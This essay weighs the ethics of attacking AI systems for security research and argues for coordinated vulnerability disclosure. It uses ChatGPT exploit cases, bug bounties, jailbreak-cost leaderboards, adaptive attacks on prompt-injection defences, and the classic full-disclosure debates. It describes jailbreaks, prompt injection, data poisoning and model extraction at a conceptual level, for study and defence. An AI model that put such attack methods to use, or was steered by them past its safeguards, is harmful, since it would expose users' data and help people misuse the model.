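# The ethics of attacking AI systems for security research, and the case for coordinated vulnerability disclosure

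## What security research on AI systems does and how findings are disclosed

Offensive security researchers attack computer systems to learn how to make them fail, then report the results. In AI research, the target may be a chatbot, an image classifier, an agent that acts on a user's behalf, or the ordinary software around any of these. A finding can help the company that runs the system repair it, but it can also help someone else abuse it, so the researcher has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

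Researchers at the security firm Parameter found that a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of a signed-in user who opened it. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that the code could list the victim's conversations, open one that the victim had never shared with the attacker, and send data from it to an outside server. The team told OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on 18 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised it to its most serious category and had a fix in place eight days later. Goyal published the method on 28 October.

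Disclosure rarely goes more smoothly than this. But Parameter could also have posted the method on 18 October, sold it, or told nobody, and the ethical debate about attack research is largely about which of these options a researcher can defend, and when.

### Research, crime and in-house testing

Parameter found a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone can use to make a system break its security or safety rules. An exploit is a working method or piece of code that uses a vulnerability. A chatbot can also behave harmfully without an attacker, which is worth reporting but is not a vulnerability. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore use "flaw" as the broadest term in *FLARE-AI*, covering any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system.

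Security research and crime look much alike in practice. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide to researchers' conduct, describes the difficulty system owners and police have in telling apart people whose "core activities appear the same". Research differs from crime in its purpose, the care the researcher takes, and what happens to the findings. Good-faith research is testing done to improve security, in a way designed to avoid harm. Parameter, for instance, demonstrated the theft of private chats using only separate test accounts, not those of real users.

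A case from three months earlier is less comfortable. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how, on 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, through which they could reach the company's internal code. To prove this without learning anything sensitive, they used one employee's account to submit a proposed change to the internal code repository. That restraint distinguishes them from thieves, but they had still taken over real employees' accounts, and no one could tell their intent from the server logs.

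Vendors (the companies or projects that make or run a system and could fix it) also attack their own products, which is often called red teaming. Longpre and colleagues place such work on a spectrum of independence, from in-house staff, through contractors, to outsiders who are independent of the vendor. In-house testers have permission from the start, and their employer normally decides what becomes public. Independent researchers often have no such permission, but there are far more of them, they have no stake in a favorable result, and they can react quickly when a new problem appears after release. They also face the hardest ethical questions, because they choose what to attack and what to publish.

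Security specialists tend to explain why anyone should want strangers to attack their systems by describing how security works. *In defense of offense* (2022), a legal article on information security research, calls security "something you do, not something you have", because people find a weakness, fix it, and then repeat the process. The article also acknowledges that some people use the results of offensive research to attack. For the cycle to work, findings must reach someone who can use them for defense, which is the purpose of disclosure.

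### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning kept by NIST, the US standards institute. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a model misreads it, as when a classifier takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
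- Data poisoning is tampering with the material a model learns from, so that the finished model fails in general or in a way the attacker has chosen.
- Model extraction is the copying of a private model, or part of it, by sending it many queries and learning from its answers.
- Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce material it learned from, which may include personal information.
- Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read, sometimes hidden in a web page or document that it handles for someone else, so that the model follows the attacker.
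- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request.

Parameter instead found a conventional web vulnerability in the software around the model, which would have been just as serious on a site with no AI in it. Such flaws are common enough that Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* lists traditional software flaws beside evasion (the use of adversarial examples), poisoning and model replication as ways to attack an AI system. The case went so well partly because the people involved were using a process developed for this sort of bug.

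### What a researcher can do with a finding

The simplest option is for the researcher to tell nobody. The vendor then learns nothing, and users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same weakness. Independent discovery of a weakness that someone has already found is called rediscovery.

In private disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness only to the vendor, who decides whether to make it public. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure also starts with a private report, but the weakness is published after a fix or an agreed period. The time between the report and publication is called the embargo.

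Full disclosure means publishing at once, without waiting for a fix. People often do this with AI systems without much deliberation. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks are posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to the difficulty even experienced researchers have in finding reporting channels. Researchers can also publish a limited notice, which warns of a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The approach can also vary with the type of finding. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which it reports to the developer in advance, from behavioural flaws.

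Finally, a researcher can sell the finding to someone other than the vendor, such as a broker, a government or a criminal group. A buyer who wants to use the weakness will pay for it only while it is unfixed, and so has an interest in the vendor not fixing it.

A bug bounty also pays the researcher, but the money comes from the vendor in return for a report. OpenAI gave Parameter $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap" for something so serious. Within days the company had raised its rates. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that base bounties for critical vulnerabilities in its core products now go up to $30,000, and exceptional ones can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous thirty days, which, going by the dates,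 should include Parameter's.

### How the dispute over disclosure ended in a compromise

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers and software companies fought over whether anyone should publish vulnerabilities at all. The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the publishers' side in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (January 2007). By his account, researchers first sent the details privately to companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened legal action. Researchers then began to announce that a vulnerability existed while withholding the details. Companies called it "theoretical" until somebody wrote an exploit, then quickly patched it. Companies began to fix vulnerabilities routinely only after researchers published the full details.

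Schneier gives an economic reason for this. A vulnerability hurts users much more than it hurts the company, so the company has little incentive to spend money fixing it without bad publicity.

The companies replied that publication led to attacks on unpatched systems, especially where the repair was difficult. In a November 2001 summary of the dispute on the mailing list Information Security News, opponents of full disclosure complain that it arms criminals. Its defenders answered that attackers sometimes knew of a vulnerability before the researcher who published it, and had shared it among themselves for months or years before the vendor heard of it. Others thought the practice was self-serving. In *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, a notice on the Bugtraq mailing list, smcalearney (2007) reports the security specialist Marcus Ranum's view that disclosure was a marketing ploy whose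 only success was a "grey-market economy in exploits".

Researchers and vendors arrived at a bargain, which Schneier describes in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* by quoting the abstract of a 2025 conference talk by Kendra Albert. The researcher keeps the vulnerability confidential for a period so that the vendor can attempt a fix, and then it becomes public. People first called this "responsible disclosure", but many now prefer "coordinated disclosure", which does not imply that researchers who disclose differently are irresponsible.

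In his 2007 essay, Schneier wrote that giving the vendor private advance notice was a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". A vendor that knows the researcher will never publish has as little reason to act as the companies that ignored researchers' reports. This is an advocate's history without figures, but the mechanism is easy to follow, and at least one recent ChatGPT case, described below, fits it well.

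Researchers and vendors sometimes need a third party to coordinate disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the relevant parties share it, and disclosing vulnerabilities and their remedies to those parties and the public. A researcher who can't make progress with a vendor can take the report to CERT/CC, which checks it, contacts the vendor and later publishes a note.

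Dave Kuszmar reported a ChatGPT jailbreak to CERT/CC after trying other routes. Heise's *ChatGPT: "Timebandit" gap turns AI into a willing malware assistant* reports that OpenAI had referred him to its bounty platform and that several US authorities, including the FBI, had shown no interest. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that OpenAI was notified on 16 December 2024 and that CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak. CERT/CC published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification, and by then OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

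### The five steps of a coordinated disclosure

Beardsley and Larson, who both led vulnerability teams at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describe the standard process in *Engaging with Security Researchers*, as part of an appeal to organisations to welcome researchers' reports. Real cases differ from this process in instructive ways.

#### Report

A researcher who finds a vulnerability sends a description to the vendor's security contact, or to a coordinator if necessary. In Beardsley and Larson's experience, reaching the right people is often the greatest difficulty. The report should let the vendor see the problem for itself. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, the company values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can use it and demonstrates the effect.

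#### Acknowledgment

The vendor confirms that it has the report, says when the researcher can expect to hear more, and may ask for further information. This step takes the least effort, yet vendors still miss it. On 29 May 2025 a researcher who goes by the name requilence (2025) wrote to OpenAI's disclosure address about what looked like a leak of other users' ChatGPT responses. The researcher received only an automated reply, even after sending a second message on 10 June. The researcher had avoided the bounty platform because its terms appeared to forbid discussing the finding publicly, even after a fix. On 15 July, after a 45-day waiting period, requilence posted a notice without technical details. OpenAI's security team replied the next morning and said that a fix was already live. One case proves little, but Schneier would have predicted this order of events.

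#### Validation

The vendor checks whether the vulnerability is real and assesses its severity, usually with a standard scoring system and sometimes in discussion with the researcher. In Parameter's case, this assessment raised the severity by one level. Reports about chatbots are harder to verify than those about older software because chatbots can fabricate text that looks exactly like someone's private data. The "leak" that requilence reported was fabricated in this way. Over-long audio files had reached the model as an empty query, and it had produced fluent, made-up answers, including a detailed financial report on a Kazakh company. The researcher apologised for the mistake.

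Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a valid report. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes reporting that ChatGPT had shown him what seemed to be a stranger's medical information. Reviewers closed the report as not reproducible. After a broader internal review, OpenAI reopened it, accepted that there was an underlying technical fault, fixed it and paid $2,000. Uzonyi writes in places as though OpenAI had confirmed that the data were genuine, but he also states that it did not. Outsiders cannot determine whether the data were genuine because only the vendor has the logs, so at this stage the researcher depends almost entirely on the vendor's diligence.

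#### Fix

The vendor repairs the vulnerability or reduces its effect, then tests that the repair works and breaks nothing else. Researchers can often help with the testing. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability Parameter found by changing two versions of ChatGPT's web software. Users had nothing to install because the software is hosted on the company's servers. When customers run their own copies, the fix must also be installed on their systems, which CERT/CC calls deployment and treats as a separate phase after the public announcement. A weakness in the model itself may not be fully repairable, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities are often only partial fixes.

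#### Publication

The researcher and vendor agree on a publication date. The vendor, and possibly the researcher, then publishes an outline of the vulnerability, its severity, what users can do about it, its CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and credit to the finder. Beardsley and Larson present this as a balance between transparency and security. Goyal published much more than an outline, including working fragments of the attack, but only after the fix was in place.

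Bug bounties have made this last step less certain. Some programmes accept a report only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing the findings without consent. In the abstract that Schneier quotes, Albert argues that such terms compromise the bargain at the centre of coordinated disclosure, because they can prohibit researchers from ever publishing. A researcher who has signed one can no longer threaten to publish, which is what made vendors respond to reports. Uzonyi faced a milder restriction. In July 2026, after the fault had been fixed and the bounty awarded, his draft account still opened with a notice that OpenAI had cleared him to tell the public only that he had submitted a report and received an award. The account has since appeared on the bounty platform.

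## Arguments for publishing attacks

An agreement that keeps a researcher quiet does harm only if publishing would have done some good. People who favour publishing attacks usually give some mix of five reasons:

1. Capable attackers will find the weakness anyway.
2. Defenders cannot build or judge defences without concrete attacks to test them on.
3. Vendors fix weaknesses faster when publication looms.
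4. Users and buyers have a claim to know the risks they bear.
5. Science needs results that others can check.

If all five premises are true, secrecy does little to stop attackers and leaves everyone else worse off. However, "publishing an attack" can mean announcing that a product has a weakness, describing roughly how the attack works, or releasing an exploit that a stranger can run. A premise that justifies announcing a weakness may not justify releasing an exploit.

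Most of the argument for publishing attacks predates chatbots. Granick (2005), a lawyer at Stanford, made it in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, responding to proposals to limit who could learn of a software vulnerability, when, and in how much detail. She argued against writing any of these limits into law.

### Capable attackers will find the weakness anyway

Granick supports this premise with law professor Peter Swire's model, in which secrecy protects a system when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and seldom talk to each other. A burglar who trips a hidden alarm may never get a second try, but someone attacking software can try thousands of times, learn from the failures and post the results, so whatever the defender has hidden soon becomes known.

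Chatbots mostly resemble software in this respect. Anyone with an account can keep rephrasing a request, and people share jailbreaks on social media. But the vendor of a hosted model can watch the attempts and block an account that makes too many, which a software maker cannot do when the program runs on the attacker's own computer.

Granick's other evidence carries over less well. By 2004, attackers had become quick at working out a vulnerability from the patch that fixed it. She cites Microsoft's figures for the time between a patch and a worm (a self-spreading program) that exploited the same vulnerability: 331 days for Nimda, 26 for Blaster and 17 for Sasser. Once a patch was out, secrecy protected almost nothing. A company that repairs a hosted chatbot doesn't hand anyone a patch to study. (It doesn't leave unpatched copies on customers' machines either, so publishing after the fix costs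 little.)

How hard it is for attackers to find a weakness on their own depends heavily on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models. The testers automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. Some of the ingredients came from public forums and code repositories, where they could be found in about fifteen minutes. Withholding a jailbreak like that would hardly slow a determined attacker.

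FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. That isn't much money for a serious attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. But AISI's testers had extensive inside access, which an ordinary attacker lacks.

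So the premise is plausible for people with skill, money or access, but it doesn't cover anyone else. Granick accepts that exploit code lets people who know nothing about security carry out attacks, and this added ability (the uplift) is central to the case against publishing. She also accepts that nobody can tell whether attackers already know of a given vulnerability, though researchers have since tried to measure how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered.

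If attackers already have an exploit, that weakens the objection that releasing working code would help them, but it isn't a reason to release the code. Users need to know that they are exposed and what they can do about it, which doesn't require giving them the exploit.

### Defenders need real attacks to test against

A better reason to release working code is that defenders can use it to test their defences. How much they learn depends on the kind of test. In a static test, researchers run a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and count how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and changes the attack until something works. Real attackers can adapt, so a defence that passes only the static test may offer little protection.

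In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that try to keep a model's attention on the user's request, a standard fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers, who beat the defences in every scenario tested.

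These figures show that a defence can fail, but they do not mean that 95% of real attacks will work. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to beat each defence and allowed itself a lot of computing power. That is normal in security research, where testers want to know the worst case.

Later work has found much the same. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks a published jailbreak defence, then rebuilds it and tests the new version against an adaptive attacker. It also describes another team's complete success against a different defence after only three changes to the attack that the defence's developers had used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several defences in this way and attributes its results to a harder test, not to errors in the original papers. That seems fair, since many developers tested against the attacks that existed at the time and the better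 attacks came afterwards.

Attack research can also show which defences work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models across nine defensive set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter, ordinary code that checks each response before the user sees it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. These results are much more useful to someone choosing a defence than another demonstration that chatbots leak secrets.

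Testing is still patchy in newer areas. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) describes adaptive evaluation of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for a different group of defences, which check an agent's actions from outside the model. Testing these defences against an attacker who knows their rules would show whether developers have some grounds for their current confidence in them or whether the reported figures never measured security.

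*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks far outperformed static ones, and suggests that safety training has largely closed the well-documented holes that static attacks use. This supports publication, since developers seem to have learned from published attacks. But it also means that a published jailbreak soon stops being a good test, and Nasr and colleagues criticise the habit of testing new defences on old prompts. The attack method and its code stay useful to researchers for longer, but a method that can adapt to new defences is also more useful to an attacker than a single prompt.

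One can accept all of this and still object that defenders can get their attacks privately. AISI does something close to this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that it works with developers to improve their safeguards. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes his AISI team's two years of work with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on GPT-5. This work hasn't made the models safe, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports another universal jailbreak found by AISI. But safeguards have improved without anyone publishing instructions for the attacks.

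Private sharing works best when the researcher knows whom to tell. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences that any company or student might have built into a product, so no single vendor could have warned everyone using them. Private reports to a few large companies also do little to help the next research group design a defence. This argument supports releasing a working attack when the target is a published technique. When the target is one company's hosted product, it mostly supports giving the attack to that company and telling everyone else which kind of defence failed.

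However, publication may not be enough to make the other vendors act. According to FAR.AI, every weakness its test exposed belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. The developers of the weaker models could have read about these attacks, but their models could still be broken for a few hundred dollars or less.

### Vendors fix faster when publication looms

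Economists have tried to measure the pressure on vendors that Schneier describes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how public disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure, with no private warning, brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed in 2010.

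This is the best evidence for the premise, but it isn't an experiment. Researchers chose which vulnerabilities to publish, and they may have been more likely to report the dangerous ones privately. If vendors also fix dangerous vulnerabilities faster, private reports will look effective even if keeping them private makes no difference.

The blog The Shape of Code, in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), shows how much this matters. Its author took data that Arora and colleagues had released, which the blog describes as covering 2001 to 2003, and plotted how long vulnerabilities went unpatched. The public ones lasted longer than the private ones, the reverse of what the premise predicts. The author then tried to correct for severity and other factors with a standard survival model:

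$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the rate at which vendors patch vulnerabilities still open at time $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the baseline rate, and $x$ is 1 for a privately disclosed vulnerability and 0 for a public one. The author averaged over the other factors to get $\beta \approx 0.3$ and concluded that patches take 35% longer after private disclosure (63% in a later version). This would support Arora and colleagues.

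But the blog's interpretation of the model seems to be backwards. In this kind of model a positive $\beta$ means a higher rate of patching, so $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ means that vendors patched the private cases *faster*. The other coefficients confirm this, since they are also positive for severe vulnerabilities and open-source vendors, and Arora and colleagues found that both were associated with faster patches. The result also changes from year to year. For a vulnerability of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply a patching rate after private disclosure of about 2.8 times the public rate in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Since the model explains little of the variation (an R² of 0.15), this hardly refutes the original study. But it suggests that the answer depends a lot on how one models the data, and that nobody should cite the blog as a successful replication.

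Another problem is that the premise is about the threat of publication, while these comparisons measure the effect of a vulnerability already being public. Suppose a researcher gives a vendor 45 days before publishing, and the vendor rushes out a patch on day 40. The threat worked, but the case counts as a fast private fix because the vulnerability wasn't yet public. Comparing public with private cases could therefore miss the effect Schneier describes.

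Besides publicity, a coordinator's involvement may also speed up vendors. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled, and suggest that CERT/CC's good communication with vendors and the value of its analysis may explain the difference. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed quickly might do well to bring in a coordinator before threatening to publish.

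The evidence for AI products is mostly individual cases. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a weakness that made the chatbot Grok leak users' personal information. A researcher at the security firm Adversa found it, and Grok's developer learned of it in June. Grok was still leaking data when the story came out in August. This case may count against the claim that the prospect of publicity speeds up fixes, since it evidently didn't produce one in two months, but users were exposed all summer and heard about it only because somebody published. Publicity can speed up a fix only if the vendor knows how to fix the problem, and some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix.

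Users' security also depends on what attackers do before a patch arrives. An earlier working paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), looked at how disclosure affects the behaviour of both attackers and vendors. If publication brings a patch four weeks earlier but attackers exploit the flaw heavily before then, users may still be worse off.

This premise supports a credible promise to publish by a certain date. The promise has to cover real detail, because vendors used to dismiss announcements without it. The researcher doesn't have to release an exploit while the vendor is working on a repair, and Granick reports that many researchers of her time had chosen not to. Under a policy that circulated from 2000, vendors had five days to respond. The researcher would then keep waiting as long as the vendor stayed in touch and kept working, and would release the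 exploit if the vendor did neither.

### Users and buyers have a claim to know the risks they bear

Granick thinks that customers have a right to know whether the products they buy are secure, and that a vendor's fear of disappointing them should not matter. The case of Bret McDanel shows how far a vendor might go to keep customers from finding out. McDanel emailed the customers of his former employer, a messaging company, to tell them that its webmail service was insecure. Prosecutors argued that he had damaged the system by revealing the flaw. He served sixteen months in prison before an appeals court overturned his conviction, by which time the government had disowned that argument.

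She adds an economic argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's rights. Some products become more valuable as more people use them, so the first vendor to reach the market has a large advantage, and vendors put off security to get there sooner. For example, companies sold wireless routers with the security features switched off because this made the routers easier to set up and saved money on support calls. Buyers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, so vendors have no reason to provide it. Published vulnerabilities help buyers tell the difference.

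Buyers of AI systems have this problem too. FAR.AI points out that developers describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one, which doesn't help a customer compare it with a competitor's. A table showing that one model costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000 is much more useful, and a buyer can use it without seeing any jailbreaks. Governments could also use a common standard when deciding what to buy. The prices are rough, since they assume an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and the organisation warns that a good score does not certify a model as secure.

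Attackers can read the table too. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole field depends on its weakest models. A public ranking saves that person the search for a weak model. This is a reason not to disclose even the existence of a weakness, though not a strong one when the search would have cost $58.

Customers' claim to know about an attack depends partly on whether they bear the risk. Nasr and colleagues note that prompt injection usually harms particular users, for example by stealing their data, while jailbreaks usually produce content that could harm the public. Grok's users had an obvious claim to know that the chatbot could leak their information. A company that buys a chatbot for its help desk has a much weaker claim to know how someone could get weapons advice from it. Most of the people at risk from that advice are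 not customers. They have an interest in hearing that the safeguards are weak, so that they can press the vendor or their government to act, but an equally strong interest in keeping the working prompt unpublished.

Granick argues that consumers sometimes need the working code itself. The printer maker Lexmark used an authentication check to stop its printers from accepting other companies' toner cartridges, and a maker of garage-door openers sued a rival over a compatible remote control. Code that bypassed these checks gave customers what they wanted, and a written description would have been useless to them. But this argument concerns locks that protect the vendor's market share. Where a safeguard protects users or the public, consumers' claim to know supports publishing a warning, a severity rating and perhaps a comparison with other products.

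### Science needs results that others can check

Nobody can tell whether a warning without details is right. Readers of requilence's notice, for instance, had no way to find out that the ChatGPT "leak" was fabricated.

Granick compares security research with the rest of science, where researchers expect to repeat each other's experiments. She quotes the microbiologist Ronald Atlas, who called independent reproducibility "the heart of the scientific process" while arguing that journals must publish even sensitive papers intact. In computer security, she says, code is the most exact way to state a result. Other people can run it to confirm the finding, test whether a patch works or set up a detection system to recognize the attack. She also says open discussion makes better programmers. She cites a researcher who said that new exploits of the buffer overrun, a common programming error, once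 appeared at a rate of ten a week but became rare after enough programmers understood the problem.

There are many reasons to check research on AI defences. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an experiment in which the attack, prompts, defence and scoring method all stayed the same. The defence showed a significant benefit in three of four test conditions, or in none, depending only on which text the experimenters placed in one internal slot. Somebody had to examine the set-up to find this, since a stronger attack wouldn't have revealed it. Scoring can also go wrong. Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that such judges can't measure robustness reliably. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this sort of reason.

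But checking doesn't have to be public. When CERT/CC reproduced Kuszmar's jailbreak, readers got independent confirmation without needing the jailbreak itself. Granick objects to proposals of this sort on the grounds that nobody can decide in a principled way whom to trust with the information. Every business will want to be included, the information will leak, and until it does the insiders will have an advantage over everyone else. This is a good objection to a law that restricts who may read a finding, but it's less convincing against a single trusted body that reproduces a result and vouches for it.

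Publishing an attack may also allow less independent checking for hosted AI than it did for traditional software. A sceptic could keep an old copy of a program and test the exploit on it years later. Once a company changes its chatbot, outsiders usually can't access the version that was attacked.

Code that proves an attack works can also be used to carry it out. Microsoft's Steven Lipner said that exploit code probably put more people at risk than could use it to protect themselves. Granick calls his view "probably wrong" at one point, but in her conclusion she accepts that many more attackers than defenders benefit from such code. The two statements are compatible if the number of people on each side isn't what matters. One defender who understands an exploit can write a rule that protects thousands of networks, so a few skilled defenders may balance many unskilled attackers. Her case depends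 on defences spreading about as easily as attacks do. They spread very easily within one hosted product, since a single fix reaches every user, but judging by FAR.AI's results, they seem to spread slowly between companies.

Her argument also assumes that computer attacks do fairly little harm. She accepts that people are far more likely to misuse security research than research in other sciences, but thinks this is tolerable because the damage is almost always economic, whereas misused microbiology could kill people. This comparison is still reasonable for most vulnerabilities, but not for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, because an attacker could then use the computer research to misuse microbiology. The attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills, as a reader of the microbiology papers would, but the model might help with some of that too, which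 a journal article can't do.

The need for checkable results is therefore a good reason to release working code when the target is a published defence that other researchers can test on a model with no dangerous knowledge. For a universal jailbreak of a deployed model that could help with such weapons, it is a reason to let a trusted outsider reproduce the attack and publish the result.

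## Arguments against publishing attacks

When a trusted outsider checks an attack in private, everyone else has to take the result on trust. Researchers have no reason to accept that cost unless publishing the attack would do real harm. People who think it would usually rely on four premises:

1. Publication gives some attackers an ability they lacked.
2. Those attackers use it before defences spread.
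3. The harm they do exceeds what defenders gain.
4. A less harmful way to get most of that gain exists.

Publishing an attack can be a mistake even if it does more good than harm, because a private report might have done nearly as much good with much less risk.

### Rescorla's doubt about looking for vulnerabilities at all

Most critics of full disclosure ask only that researchers warn the vendor first. The security researcher Eric Rescorla went further in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), questioning whether looking for vulnerabilities makes anyone safer, even when the vendor has time to prepare a patch.

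Suppose a researcher reports a vulnerability and the vendor releases a patch. The announcement tells attackers where to look, and they attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Call the cost of those attacks $C_{pub}$. Now suppose the researcher had never looked. With some probability $p$, an attacker finds the same vulnerability later and exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of $C_{priv}$. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor releases a patch, and the public attacks follow as before. So finding the vulnerability was worthwhile only if

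$$C_{pub} < p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub})$$

If attackers are certain to find it ($p = 1$), disclosure always wins, because it spares users the secret attacks. If $p$ is 0.1, the secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones. (Later estimates of $p$ vary a lot.)

Researchers could also make software safer by finding and helping to fix so many vulnerabilities that few remain. If so, they should find new ones in a given program less and less often. Rescorla looked for such a decline in public vulnerability records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. This doesn't show that the rate was constant, and the records don't measure how hard people were looking. Still, people who defend vulnerability research because it improves software should be able to show some improvement.

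Rescorla's inequality is much easier to satisfy for a hosted chatbot, because $C_{pub}$ is small when a fix leaves no unpatched copies behind.

His doubt about supply, however, seems to fit jailbreaks rather well. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models. Blocking one would barely inconvenience an attacker, but publishing one wouldn't help much either, so a large supply reduces both the benefit and the harm of disclosure.

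### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask more generally whether a given piece of published knowledge is more useful for causing harm or for preventing it.

Shevlane and Dafoe started from a debate about GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these ideas made sense for software vulnerabilities, but that nobody had shown they held for AI.

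#### What publication does for attackers

The first factor is what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility. If everyone publishes because they expect somebody else to do so soon, they make that expectation come true. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to set a norm, but a researcher who withholds a jailbreak may still see a rival post it the next day.

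The second factor is whether attackers can understand and apply published research. This depends on whether they follow it and on what else they need. A published exploit may be enough, while a theoretical result may require money, equipment and years of further work. It also depends on how easily they can use defensive knowledge for attacks. For example, attackers can learn from a detection system's design how to avoid it.

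Publishing an attack most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code widens the zone to include people with almost no skill. If only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, the zone also includes very capable attackers.

#### What publication does for defenders

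Publishing an attack does little to warn defenders who already know about the problem, and defenders might have worked out the defensive idea without the publication. They also need to be able to apply what they read. The benefit further depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute.

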